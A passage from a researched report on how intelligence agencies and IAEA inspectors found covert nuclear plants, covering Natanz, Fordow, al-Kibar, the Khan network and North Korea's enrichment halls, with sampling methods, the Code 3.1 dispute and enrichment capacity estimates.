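Fordow shows that the IAEA can meet the one-month goal when a sample is urgent, but only just. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Environmental sample analysis*, a large SIMS instrument at the European Commission's laboratory in Karlsruhe can find the uranium particles among millions of specks of dust and measure all the isotopes in selected ones within 24 hours. Most of the time goes on shipping, screening, preparation and waiting for a free instrument. The Karlsruhe laboratory can handle only about 100 samples a year, and the IAEA analyzes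 more than 400.

Boyer and colleagues proposed putting automatic samplers inside declared enrichment plants to collect dust from the air continuously. Inspectors could analyze some of it on site with an instrument that vaporizes particles with a laser and measures how much light each uranium isotope absorbs. The results might be less accurate than a laboratory's, but each sample would have a date, which the swipes at Fordow lacked. False alarms would be a risk, since an earlier automatic enrichment monitor at a British plant had produced several, and the plant's operator, Urenco, had more confidence in swipes. The samplers would help only at plants that a state had declared and let inspectors equip.

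A more recent method makes it quicker to examine the cloth itself. *Mapping of uranium particles on J-type swipes with microextraction-ICP-MS* (Bradley, Burleson and colleagues, 2024) describes work at Oak Ridge on the small cellulose swipes that inspectors use on their own hands and clothes before entering a plant. A probe presses against one spot on the swipe, washes it with a little acid and sends the liquid straight to a mass spectrometer. It can cover 34 spots in about 45 minutes. This maps where the uranium is and how enriched it is at each spot, without dissolving the swipe.

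In tests, the method measured the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 to within 5% of the correct value. It could tell natural from depleted uranium and found depleted particles mixed with clay. It was less accurate for the rarer isotopes, with an error of 23% in one measurement of uranium-236. It also covered only about three-quarters of the swipe, so it could miss a particle.

Bradley and colleagues suggest using the technique to choose which swipes deserve a full analysis. It may be especially useful for inspectors' own control swipes. Laboratories usually check these by irradiating them in a reactor, which is fast but not very sensitive to small amounts of uranium. A more sensitive quick check could show sooner whether an unexpected particle came from an inspector's clothing.

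However, the test particles were 5 to 20 micrometers across. A 5-micrometer particle contains about 125 times as much uranium as the one-micrometer particles that SIMS can measure, so the method has not yet been shown to work on the smallest dust.

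## How Natanz and Fordow were found

Inspectors could take swipe samples in Iran's centrifuge buildings only after someone had told them which buildings to visit. The public learned about Natanz, one of Iran's two main enrichment plants, in August 2002, and about the other, Fordow, near the city of Qom, in September 2009. American officials say they knew about both earlier.

Until 2002, inspections in Iran had turned up nothing alarming. In 1992, after press reports of undeclared plants, Iran let IAEA inspectors visit every site they chose, and the agency reported that everything it had seen was consistent with peaceful use (Treverton 2013, *The 2007 NIE on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, a case study for the CIA).

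### The press conference of August 2002

On 14 August 2002, Alireza Jafarzadeh told reporters in Washington that Iran was building two secret nuclear sites, one near Natanz and one near Arak. He was the American spokesman of the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group. He described the Arak site as a heavy water project (Jafarzadeh, 2002, *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects*). Some reactors well suited to making plutonium need heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen.

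He described the Natanz site in detail. He said it lay on the old road from Kashan to Natanz, about 40 km southeast of Kashan, and was disguised as a project to stop the desert from spreading. Two construction companies, which he named, had started work two years earlier and would finish the buildings in three months, when equipment installation would begin. The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI) ran the project through a front company in Tehran, "Kala-Electric", whose street address he gave. He also said the AEOI had quarreled with local officials because it refused to tell them what it was building, and that even the province's deputy governor could not get in.

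Much of this proved correct. Albright and Hinderstein (2003), in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*, also put the plant about 40 km southeast of Kashan. The front company was the Kalaye Electric Company, and inspectors later found particles of enriched uranium in its workshop. The building schedule was too optimistic, since the larger of the two plants at the site was still unfinished six months later.

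The serious mistake was about the plant's purpose. Jafarzadeh did not mention enrichment or centrifuges, and Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002) reported that the group called Natanz a nuclear fuel production plant and research lab. A fuel plant makes reactor fuel from uranium that has usually been enriched elsewhere. It cannot make highly enriched uranium, so Natanz would have mattered much less if the group had been right.

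A State Department spokesman said the same day that he could not comment on the claims because they involved intelligence matters, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group.

### What American intelligence already knew

The American government had probably been watching Natanz for months by then. In December 2002, Mark Hibbs reported in the trade journal *Nuclear Fuel* that analysts at US intelligence agencies and national laboratories had suspected a secret enrichment plant there for about a year. Western officials told him that the suspicion was based partly on high-resolution reconnaissance images and supported by information about Iran's purchases. They also said that the IAEA had received the exact coordinates of both sites about six months before his article, and that a few of its staff had then examined commercial satellite photographs.

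If those dates are right, the suspicion goes back to about the end of 2001, and the IAEA knew where to look by about June 2002, two months before the press conference. *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), a post by the nonproliferation researcher Jeffrey Lewis on the blog Arms Control Wonk, quotes Hibbs at length and argues that the opposition group only passed on secondhand information.

Lewis adds circumstantial evidence. The Clinton administration had worked hard to stop other countries from helping Iran build a uranium conversion plant at Esfahan. A book by the journalist Ron Suskind reported that American intelligence had recruited Urs Tinner, a member of the Khan network, which sold centrifuge technology to Iran. This evidence makes it likely that Washington knew Iran wanted centrifuges, but it doesn't show that it knew about Natanz.

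George Tenet, then the CIA's director, said in *Iraq and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) that it was "flat wrong" to say that reports from the Iranian opposition had surprised his agency. His statement is weaker evidence than it first appears. He named no site, and he was talking about reports from "last year", which would be 2003. He was also defending the CIA's reputation after it had misjudged Iraq.

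Accounts differ on what the IAEA knew. In February 2003 the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), a small research group in Washington, wrote that the agency had not known about Natanz until the opposition group revealed it. But according to Lewis, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, confirmed the six-month date to the Associated Press. The IAEA wrote in its June 2003 report that ElBaradei had asked Iran in September 2002 about a large underground facility that the media had reported in August, and mentioned no earlier tip. That omission proves little, because the IAEA depends on confidential information from states and has good reason not to disclose it.

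The evidence that the United States knew about the site before the public did is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that the IAEA did is mixed. *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006* (Gerami and Goldschmidt, 2012) recounts that the public learned of the site from the opposition group's press conference, which drew worldwide attention.

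### The satellite images of December 2002

David Albright and Corey Hinderstein, of the Institute for Science and International Security, used the group's description to locate both sites, and the institute bought commercial satellite images of them. In *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*, published on 12 December 2002, Albright and Hinderstein (2002) concluded that Natanz was unlikely to be a fuel plant and was possibly an enrichment plant. They judged from the buildings that gas centrifuges were the most likely method. The plant did not appear to be operating.

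Lewis credits Hinderstein, who appeared on CNN, with being the first to publicly identify Natanz as a centrifuge plant. The image alone was not enough. As the Arms Control Association noted, the institute identified the heavy water plant at Arak from the photograph, but its conclusion about Natanz also drew on unnamed "other sources". That autumn, the IAEA had similarly combined commercial images with information from its member states.

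The American government spoke more freely the next day. In the State Department's *Briefing by Spokesperson Richard Boucher on Developments in Iran's Nuclear Program* (2002), Boucher described a service road, several small structures and perhaps three large ones that Iran was building below ground level. Workers had already covered some of them with earth. He argued that Iran had never meant to declare the plant, and that enrichment made no economic sense for a country that each year burned off natural gas containing more energy than its planned reactors would produce. He also said the United States had discussed both sites with the IAEA, but did not say when.

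The photographs were taken at a fortunate time, because a buried hall is easiest to see before it is covered. Later images would have shown much less. Lewis suspects that American officials knew this and timed their IAEA briefing for the best moment to buy incriminating pictures.

### The IAEA's first visit

ElBaradei had planned to visit Natanz in October 2002. Iran postponed the trip, then canceled a new date in December. In a television speech on 9 February 2003, President Mohammad Khatami acknowledged the enrichment plant, along with uranium mines and plants for conversion and fuel production. ElBaradei arrived on 21 February with his safeguards experts, and Iran formally declared two plants at Natanz during the two-day visit.

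The smaller plant at Natanz, a pilot plant, was nearly complete. Iran had installed over 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings and intended to install the rest by the end of the year. The larger plant was to hold more than 50,000 centrifuges, which Iran planned to start installing in early 2005. The Arms Control Association (2003) reported that ElBaradei found the site more advanced than the agency had realized.

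No centrifuge at Natanz was enriching uranium yet. Iran planned to start the pilot plant in June 2003, beginning with tests of single machines. The larger plant began operating in February 2007, four and a half years after the press conference. Exposure did not stop Iran from building either plant, but both started up under IAEA inspection.

### Who told the opposition group?

The group said its information came from sources inside the Iranian government. Jafarzadeh thanked the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition organization, for help from its command inside Iran. Lewis believes instead that somebody leaked American intelligence to the group at about the time the IAEA received its briefing. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran*, many people believe the information came from Israeli intelligence.

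The argument over who discovered Natanz has continued for years. In 2007, John Negroponte, a former US Director of National Intelligence, told PBS that opponents of the regime inside Iran had revealed the enrichment work. The NCRI issued a press release celebrating the remark. Lewis (2007), in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz*, replied that Negroponte was not Director of National Intelligence in 2002.

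Jafarzadeh's details only partly identify the source. Satellite images could not have shown contractors' names, an office address or a quarrel with the governor's staff, so at least part of the information came from people in Iran. They could have been the group's own sources, or informants for a foreign intelligence service that passed their reports to the group. The mistake about the plant's purpose is also ambiguous. Someone who knew the builders but not the design could easily have made it. It is harder to explain if the group had received the full American assessment, which by Hibbs's account already pointed to enrichment, although details can be lost in a leak.

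### A mountain near Qom

After Natanz came under inspection, intelligence services expected Iran to build another plant in secret. An official explained why at the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009). Inspectors would notice if Iran began making weapon-grade uranium at Natanz, and if Iran expelled them, everybody would assume the worst. The obvious alternative was to build a second, secret underground plant.

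The first clue that officials have described came in 2006, when the CIA noticed that Iran had moved an anti-aircraft battery to a mountain near Qom, according to TIME's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure* (2009). Something important was evidently going on there, but the battery alone was not enough to identify it. The site was a tunnel complex on a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, which could have used the tunnels for many purposes.

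Roland Jacquard, a security consultant in Paris, told TIME that some analysts were sure the site was nuclear. Others warned that it could be a decoy to hold Western attention while Iran worked elsewhere. He said the doubts faded as American and European services pooled what they knew, including what the Americans had learned by infiltrating Iranian computers. Leon Panetta, who became CIA director in early 2009, said the agency then spent months on covert operations to learn more, but he would not describe them.

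Officials gave different accounts of when they became confident about the site. *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*, a set of U.S. government talking points, dates the increase in confidence to early 2009. Intelligence from that year showed Iran installing the infrastructure that centrifuges need. At the White House briefing, an official said there had been information "from the very beginning" that Iran intended the site as a covert centrifuge plant. Both accounts could be true if the early information was suggestive but too thin to rely on. Robert Gates, then defense secretary, said only that intelligence officials had been monitoring the area for "at least a couple of years", according to CENTCOM, the U.S. military command for the Middle East.

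When reporters asked why the United States had let Iran nearly finish the plant, the official answered that such a facility could have had several uses early in construction, so the three governments waited until nobody could deny its purpose. Experience with Iraq probably made them more cautious, since another official said they had learned that such presentations had to be very credible.

Diplomacy also affected the timing of the disclosure. Iran had agreed to meet the United States and five other powers on 1 October 2009. A Western diplomat quoted in Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site* said that going public earlier would have brought accusations of wrecking the talks. According to TIME, the Europeans still wanted to expose the plant at once, while the Americans preferred to wait.

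### Five days in September 2009

That summer, the American, British and French governments told their intelligence services to prepare a joint briefing for the IAEA. American leaders wanted it ready by the third week of September.

Iran moved first, writing to ElBaradei on 21 September that it had decided to build a new pilot plant to enrich uranium to at most 5% and that the necessary infrastructure was in place. It promised further information "in an appropriate and due time." The letter was so vague that American officials could only assume it referred to the site they had been watching.

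The three countries briefed the IAEA in Vienna on 24 September, according to *Existence of a Covert Uranium Enrichment Facility in Iran* (2009), a State Department cable to American embassies. The next morning, at a summit in Pittsburgh, Presidents Barack Obama and Nicolas Sarkozy and Prime Minister Gordon Brown publicly revealed the plant. Obama said its size and configuration were "inconsistent with a peaceful program."

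This time no opposition group had named the site. An Iranian exile group had recently publicized what it said were unknown nuclear weapons sites, but the State Department told its embassies that none of them was believed to be the plant at Qom.

White House officials believed Iran wrote the letter because it had learned that the plant had been discovered and hoped to forestall the accusation. In the U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, issued the same day, the intelligence agencies answered the question of Iran's motive with "We do not know." Global Issues' *NIE Reveals Qom Facility Followed 2007 Bush Threats* (2009), an article skeptical of the American account, cited that answer and suggested that Iran had come forward because it felt less threatened by an American attack than it had in early 2007. The timing, days before a planned disclosure, fits the White House's explanation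 better, but officials never explained how Iran had found out.

### What inspectors found in the tunnels

Iran agreed to an inspection on 4 October 2009 and sent the IAEA preliminary design information on 18 October. Inspectors visited on 26 and 27 October, about a month after the announcement, and Iran let them into every part of the plant. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009), dated 16 November, describes what they saw.

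The plant, which Iran called the Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant, lay about 20 km north of Qom. It was designed to hold about 3,000 centrifuges in 16 cascades. The mounting pads were in place, but there were no centrifuges. The main gas pipes, water pipes, electrical cables and UF6 vessels were also in place but not connected. Iran said it had brought no nuclear material to the site and planned to start operations in 2011.

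Outside stood a utilities building with transformers and water chillers, so Fordow was not entirely without visible support equipment.

The inspectors also found that the plant was consistent with the extensive design details that several states had given the IAEA. Satellites cannot photograph the inside of a mountain, so these details must have come from people, documents, computers or intercepted messages. Unlike a general claim that Iran was hiding something, they were specific enough for inspectors to check.

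| | Natanz | Fordow |
|---|---|---|
| Clues that officials or reporters have described | Reconnaissance images, Iran's purchases | An anti-aircraft battery, tunnels, infiltrated computers |
| Start of American suspicion | About the end of 2001 | 2006 |
| Public disclosure | 14 August 2002 | 25 September 2009 |
| Building work before disclosure | About two years | Two to three years on the plant, with earlier work on the site from 2002 |
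| First IAEA visit | 21–22 February 2003 | 26–27 October 2009 |
| Centrifuges at that visit | Over 100 casings, none enriching uranium | None |

Neither plant was running when it was found, so electricity use, heat and leaking gas could hardly have revealed either one, and no one has said publicly that they did. Fordow's smaller size may explain why analysts took longer to understand it. At Habib's estimate of about 500 square meters per 1,000 centrifuges, the 50,000 planned for Natanz need about 25,000 square meters, or more than three soccer fields, while the 3,000 planned for Fordow need only about 1,500. Iran also had to dig the large halls at Natanz from the surface, but at Fordow it could install the equipment inside a mountain.

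### When did Iran start building?

In a letter of 28 October 2009, Iran told the IAEA that it had chosen Fordow as a backup. It said that growing threats of military attack had led it to prepare "contingency centers" for various organizations, and that Natanz was among the threatened targets. According to the letter, the AEOI asked for one of these centers so that enrichment could continue if Natanz was bombed. It received the Fordow site in the second half of 2007, and construction of the plant started then.

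The IAEA responded with satellite images that indicated construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006 onward. Several states also alleged that design work on the plant had begun in 2006.

These accounts are mostly compatible. Iran said that Fordow was already a "constructed and prepared" center when the AEOI received it, which would explain the earlier digging. The images could show when somebody worked on the mountain but not what the tunnels were for. Only the claim about design work in 2006 directly contradicted Iran, and the states that made it did not publish their evidence. The IAEA therefore asked to meet the project manager and the designers and to see the original engineering drawings.

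Critics of the American account thought Iran might be right about when construction began. Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009) cited an analysis of satellite images by the Institute for Science and International Security as grounds for doubting that it began before March 2007. The later Global Issues article relied on the November 2007 intelligence estimate, in which American agencies judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in 2003. The estimate defined that program to include secret enrichment. It is hard to see how the agencies could have reached that judgment if they had firmly believed in 2007 that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant near Qom.

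The argument is better evidence of what the agencies had concluded by 2007 than of what Iran was doing. TIME's account suggests that they may have seen tunnels without yet knowing their purpose. In September 2009, the U.S. government said that the new plant did not contradict the estimate, and that it still believed Iran had halted its weapons program in 2003.

### The dispute over Code 3.1

The starting date mattered because Iran's legal duty depended on it. Subsidiary Arrangements set out how a state's safeguards agreement works in practice. Code 3.1 of these arrangements covers how early a state must give the IAEA design information on a new nuclear plant.

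The original Code 3.1, which had applied to Iran since 1976, required a state to report a new plant no later than 180 days before nuclear material entered it. A state could therefore build an entire enrichment plant without reporting it, as long as it kept uranium out. In 1992, the year after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret program, the IAEA's Board of Governors called for a stricter version. The modified Code 3.1 requires a state to report a new plant as soon as it decides to build it, and to send more information as the design develops.

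Iran did not accept early declaration for a decade. By December 2002, according to the State Department, every other state with nuclear material under safeguards had accepted it. Iran agreed during ElBaradei's visit in February 2003 and confirmed this in a letter of 26 February. Natanz had come to light while the old rules still applied to Iran, and Fordow came to light after they had changed.

In March 2007, Iran told the IAEA that it was going back to the old version, and it kept to this position after the disclosure. Crail's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* reported President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's argument that countries must inform the agency six months before they feed gas into an enrichment plant. Ahmadinejad said Iran had given 18 months' notice and deserved appreciation.

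The IAEA replied that Iran could not change the rule alone and that the modified code therefore still applied. Its legal adviser had said in March 2009, six months before the letter about Fordow, that neither party could amend or suspend such provisions without the other's agreement.

| When Iran decided to build Fordow | Iran's duty by its own reading | Iran's duty by the IAEA's reading |
|---|---|---|
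| Before March 2007 | Report the decision at once | Report the decision at once |
| In the second half of 2007, as Iran said | Report 180 days before nuclear material arrived | Report the decision at once |

American officials relied on the first row. They said that construction began before March 2007, so Iran had broken the rule whichever version applied afterward. They never published the evidence for that date, but the IAEA's finding did not depend on it. The agency wrote in its November report that even if Iran had decided to build the plant in the second half of 2007, its failure to notify the agency until September 2009 was inconsistent with its obligations.

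Fordow was due to start operating in 2011, so the old version of the code would have let Iran wait until some time between mid-2010 and mid-2011 to declare it. The modified version required Iran to do so no later than 2007.

Whether or not Code 3.1 applied, building a new enrichment plant defied the UN Security Council, which had demanded since 2006 that Iran suspend all enrichment-related activity.

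### Why 3,000 centrifuges looked wrong

The three governments treated the size of the hall as evidence of its purpose. A power reactor needs tonnes of low-enriched uranium every year, while a bomb needs only kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The U.S. government pointed out that Iran had planned 54,000 centrifuges at Natanz to supply its one power reactor, at Bushehr. At that rate, 3,000 of the same machines would take 18 years to make one year's fuel for the reactor.

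American intelligence agencies estimated that the same 3,000 machines could make enough highly enriched uranium for about one weapon a year. The White House official put it at "a bomb or two." The figure depends heavily on the machines and on what Iran fed into them, as the output of Natanz at the time shows.

By Iran's figures, the operators there fed in 10,395 kg of UF6 and produced 924 kg of low-enriched UF6 between 18 November 2008 and 30 October 2009. If the product averaged 3.5% uranium-235, a common level for reactor fuel, this took about 2,100 SWU. About 3,900 centrifuges were running at the end of the period, so each did a little over half a SWU a year. At that rate, 3,000 machines would do roughly 1,700 SWU a year. They would need about three years to make one SQ of highly enriched uranium from natural uranium, which takes some 5,000 SWU.

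Iran could have gone faster with better machines, and it told inspectors that it could reconfigure the hall for more advanced types. It could also have started with uranium that was already low-enriched. Habib estimates that making a bomb from such material takes about 1,500 SWU, which 3,000 machines performing like those at Natanz could have supplied in less than a year. But Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium was at Natanz, under the IAEA's cameras and seals.

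The hall's size was strong evidence that Fordow was not a commercial fuel plant, but Iran had not claimed that it was. Iran described Fordow as a pilot plant and a backup. Having 3,000 centrifuges was sensible for a backup, since that was about three-quarters of the number running at Natanz in November 2009. Iran's stated fear of attack was also plausible, since both plants came under attack in 2025.

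The backup explanation does not account for why Iran kept the plant secret from inspectors. Gates thought the secrecy alone proved the plant illicit, because a peaceful program would have had no reason to bury it so deep or to be deceptive about it. Iran could reply that telling the IAEA might also have alerted whoever was planning to bomb the site. That is a reason to object to the early-declaration rule, but it doesn't excuse a state bound by it.

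American intelligence agencies judged that the civilian AEOI was responsible for Fordow, even though the site was on a military base. They also listed centrifuge research as a possible use of the hall.

### The question of other plants

Fordow would have needed its own supply of UF6. The Carnegie Endowment (2009), an American research institute, argued that Iran would probably not risk diverting UF6 from its declared conversion plant at Esfahan, because the IAEA would be likely to notice. Iran might therefore have built a secret conversion plant as well, or bought UF6 illegally. Kemp's proposal to search for conversion plants relies on the same link between secret enrichment and secret conversion.

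The IAEA's November report described no such conversion plant, but the agency told Iran that its late declaration of Fordow had reduced confidence that there were no other undeclared nuclear facilities. Iran replied that it had no other undeclared plants under construction or in operation, and that it would report any future ones "according to Iran's obligations to the Agency." The two sides disagreed about what those obligations were, so the promise was weaker than it seemed. On 6 November, the IAEA asked Iran to confirm that it had not decided to build another plant.

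Iran had also sent design information for a planned power reactor at Darkhovin on 22 September, the day after the Fordow letter. The IAEA had been asking for it since December 2007. Iran said in both letters that it was acting out of a desire to cooperate, not a legal duty.

Later that November, the IAEA's Board of Governors passed a resolution against Iran over Fordow. Iran's envoy, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, responded that Iran would stop any cooperation beyond its commitments, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*.

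## The wider record: early finds, late finds and false alarms

Foreign intelligence services found both Natanz and Fordow before Iran had enriched any uranium there. Many people have expected such early detection to be normal. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the IAEA wrote in 1983 that intelligence services would probably detect another state's construction of any significant undeclared plant. Iraq had already begun its calutron program by then, but outsiders did not identify it until 1990 and 1991. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* puts the cost of Iraq's nuclear effort at more than $10 billion and its staff at 10,000 or more.

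Here, finding a plant "in time" means finding it before it has made one significant quantity (SQ), roughly enough material for a first bomb.

The IAEA has seldom found undeclared facilities without help from intelligence agencies. Baker counts four states where it investigated what turned out to be such facilities. Tips from intelligence agencies were the main reason it investigated in Syria, North Korea and Iran, and in Iraq it had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. Its ordinary work did not provide the lead in any of the four. Judging the IAEA by these cases is a little unfair, since almost all of them come from states without an Additional Protocol in force, where its inspectors had few rights to look around.

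### Four kinds of source

Intelligence on hidden plants comes from people, intercepts, imagery and procurement records. People who work on a program, supply it or defect from it can describe it from the inside. Intercepts are messages and files that an intelligence service takes from phones, networks or computers without the owner's consent. Imagery means photographs, now mostly from satellites. Procurement records are the orders, customs forms, bank transfers and shipping papers created by a program's purchases.

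Human sources are often best at explaining what a building is for. The National Academies give the example of Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who publicly described Israel's undeclared weapons work, and note that even Iraq and North Korea had high-level defectors. They also describe a proposal called societal verification, in which states would require their citizens to report breaches of an agreement to an international body and would protect those who did. A government that planned to cheat could screen its staff but never be certain of them. However, North Korea seems very unlikely to pass such a law, and informants can be mistaken or dishonest.

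Analysts can use imagery to date construction and locate a building, but they cannot see inside once the roof is finished. Procurement records can show what a state is trying to build, often years before there is a building to photograph, but not where.

Purchases are a signature of centrifuge programs because the programs need goods that few companies make. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Indicators of Clandestine Production of Highly Enriched Uranium Using Gas Centrifuges* lists goods such as special aluminum alloys, very strong steel, magnets, vacuum valves and precision machine tools. All of these have other uses, so many orders are innocent. The signature also fades once a state has stocked up or learned to make the parts itself. According to the institute, a few workers in a clean shop can make centrifuge components once they have the materials.

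Smugglers also hide behind front companies and forged documents, but their shipments and payments still pass through ordinary ports and banks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies spent two years on a pilot project that searched public data for traces of this trade. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues in *Signals in the Noise* that data science can expose illicit nuclear trade this way.

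### Libya and the Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied centrifuge blueprints while working for Urenco in the Netherlands and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment plant. He then sold old Pakistani parts and blueprints on the black market. Wood and colleagues write that Iraq turned him down because it feared a sting operation, but that Iran and Libya bought from him.

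Khan's customers had to trust his suppliers, and American and British intelligence infiltrated the supply chain. Tenet, the CIA's director, said in 2004 that his agency's spies had penetrated the network over several years. A British inquiry led by Lord Butler reported the same year that by April 2000 British intelligence had evidence that Khan was supplying enrichment equipment to a Middle Eastern customer, thought to be Libya.

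In October 2003 the United States and Britain had a German-owned ship, the BBC China, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto. It was carrying centrifuge parts made in Malaysia to Libya. Libya had already opened secret talks with Britain in March, but the seizure made its enrichment program hard to deny. On 19 December, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear, chemical and long-range missile programs. Most of its centrifuge equipment went to the United States.

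Libya had by then assembled only small test groups of machines. It had ordered 10,000 P-2 centrifuges, which at about 5 SWU each would have performed 50,000 SWU a year, enough for ten SQs. The discovery was therefore very early. The services were slower to act, because arresting suppliers in 2000 would have exposed the informants and probably left parts of the network intact. Khan's people kept shipping to Libya for three more years while the services mapped the network.

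### Al-Kibar: a reactor that never ran

The building that Israel destroyed at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria, held a reactor, not an enrichment or reprocessing plant. It belongs in this record because Syria hid it for years, even though a reactor is supposed to be the part of a plutonium program that a state cannot hide. A reactor does not give off the heat that reveals it until it runs.

American officials described the search to reporters in April 2008. They had suspected nuclear cooperation between Syria and North Korea for years, and by 2006 they had found a large unexplained building near the Euphrates in satellite images. Syria had put walls and a roof around the reactor to disguise its shape, so the Americans could not tell from the images what the building was. They identified it in 2007, when they received photographs taken inside and outside during construction. The photographs showed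 a reactor resembling the one at Yongbyon. According to press accounts, Israeli agents copied them from a Syrian official's computer, though the accounts differ on whether this happened in Vienna or London.

Israel bombed the nearly complete Syrian reactor on 6 September 2007. Syria then cleared the wreckage and put up another building on the site. Western governments did not tell the IAEA about the reactor until April 2008, when there was no reactor left to inspect.

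IAEA inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and their samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the uranium came from the Israeli missiles, an explanation the agency thought unlikely. Procurement records were also evidence against Syria, which had bought a large quantity of barite, a mineral used in radiation shielding. Syria said the barite was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but Baker recounts that, according to the shipping papers, it was for filtering acid.

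In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared. Inspectors later sampled three other sites they suspected were linked to al-Kibar, and in 2025 the agency reported particles of processed natural uranium at one of them. The particles confirmed the link to nuclear work but played no part in finding the reactor.

### North Korea: a program without an address

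American intelligence knew that North Korea was trying to enrich uranium long before it could publicly identify a plant. McGoldrick (2003), in *The DPRK Enrichment Program*, summarized the evidence from officials' statements and press reports. North Korea had tried in 1999 to get frequency converters, which drive centrifuge motors, from Japan. In 2000 it had sought large quantities of high-grade aluminum and equipment for feeding and withdrawing uranium gas. By the American account, North Korean officials admitted the program when American diplomats confronted them in October 2002. North Korea later denied having admitted it.

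The purchases did not show where the program was. Press reports named three suspected sites, one at the Academy of Sciences near Pyongyang and two in remote northern areas. None was at Yongbyon or Kangson, the two places where the IAEA now reports that North Korea enriches uranium.

Purchases were also a poor guide to the program's size. McGoldrick described a possible plant of some 2,000 centrifuges, each producing about 1 SWU per year. At about 5,000 SWU per SQ of highly enriched uranium, the plant would need two and a half years to make one SQ. The CIA reportedly expected a plant that could supply two or more weapons a year by the middle of the decade, which would take about 10,000 SWU a year. The estimates differed fivefold because the analysts assumed different amounts of foreign help.

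Confidence then fell. In February 2007 an American intelligence official told the Senate that the agencies had only moderate confidence that North Korea was pursuing production-scale enrichment. In 2008, Wood and colleagues wrote that inspectors had reportedly found traces of highly enriched uranium on North Korean documents, but that no evidence of an enrichment plant had emerged.

North Korea itself revealed an enrichment plant at Yongbyon on 12 November 2010, when it showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, a hall with what his hosts said were 2,000 centrifuges. They said the hall had a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year and was already making low-enriched uranium for reactor fuel, but Hecker could not check whether the machines were running. At that capacity, the hall could have made about one and a half SQs of highly enriched uranium a year.

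His hosts also said they had begun the work in April 2009, the month North Korea expelled the foreign inspectors. Hecker doubted that anyone could install so many machines in 19 months without practicing elsewhere first. Satellites had been photographing Yongbyon for decades, but North Korea had fitted out the hall inside an existing building, and no government had publicly identified it before the visit.

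### Kangson and the newest hall

The most likely candidate for "elsewhere" is Kangson, a site on the edge of Pyongyang. In July 2018 the journalist Ankit Panda identified it in *The Diplomat* as a secret enrichment plant. American officials told him that construction began around 2002, that the plant had been running since about 2003, and that they had known of it for more than a decade. If the officials were right, North Korea was already enriching uranium there when American confidence dropped in 2007.

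Outside analysts could examine the building at Kangson only from above. Baker cites it as an example of what satellite images can suggest, since its size, location, heat, security and installations all fit an enrichment plant. Analysts can detect heat without an infrared sensor by looking for a roof where snow does not settle, although snow also fails to settle on any well-heated factory. In December 2020 Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, argued that Kangson looked more like a workshop for centrifuge parts than an enrichment plant.

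The IAEA first mentioned the site in *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2020), dated 3 September. That November its director general, Rafael Grossi, said the agency had been "a bit more prudent" at first, but that further analysis had shown nuclear activity there, according to Daum's *IAEA suspects Kangson facility of enriched uranium production*. Doubt about the site lessened in September 2024, when North Korean media published photographs of Kim Jong Un among rows of centrifuges. Grossi later said the hall in the pictures was consistent with Kangson.

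Analysts followed the next plant almost from the start of construction. CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimates that work on a new building at Yongbyon began in mid-December 2024 and that the exterior was finished in early June 2025. On 9 June 2025 Grossi said that the building had dimensions and features similar to Kangson. UN News (2025) reported that the IAEA was watching from a distance because North Korea denied it access. By April 2026, CSIS could also see generators, fuel tanks and cooling units at the building, according to Euronews (2026). Grossi said, however, that any increase in production was "not easy to calculate" without a visit.

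On 3 June 2026, North Korean state media published a photograph of Kim Jong Un in the new hall without giving its location (Davenport 2026, *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*). The IAEA matched the pictures to the Yongbyon building (ExchangeMonitor 2026), and in August it estimated that the building's two floors could hold up to 28 cascades. Enrichment also appeared to have begun in January in an annex built at Kangson in 2024 (The Star 2026, *New nuclear facilities emerge*).

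Even so, the IAEA could not confirm how many centrifuges each cascade contained, how well they performed or how much they ran, according to Financial News (2026), so estimates of total output depend on assumptions about the machines. VERTIC, a London verification research group, puts North Korea's capacity at about 90,900 SWU a year, enough for about 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). That is about 13 SQs a year, and the estimated capacity is more than eleven times what Hecker's hosts claimed in 2010.

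Analysts made this latest discovery quickly in large part because of the site. They already watched Yongbyon closely, and they could compare the building there with the one at Kangson. They would have had neither advantage with a country's first enrichment hall in an industrial town.

### Iraq's aluminum tubes

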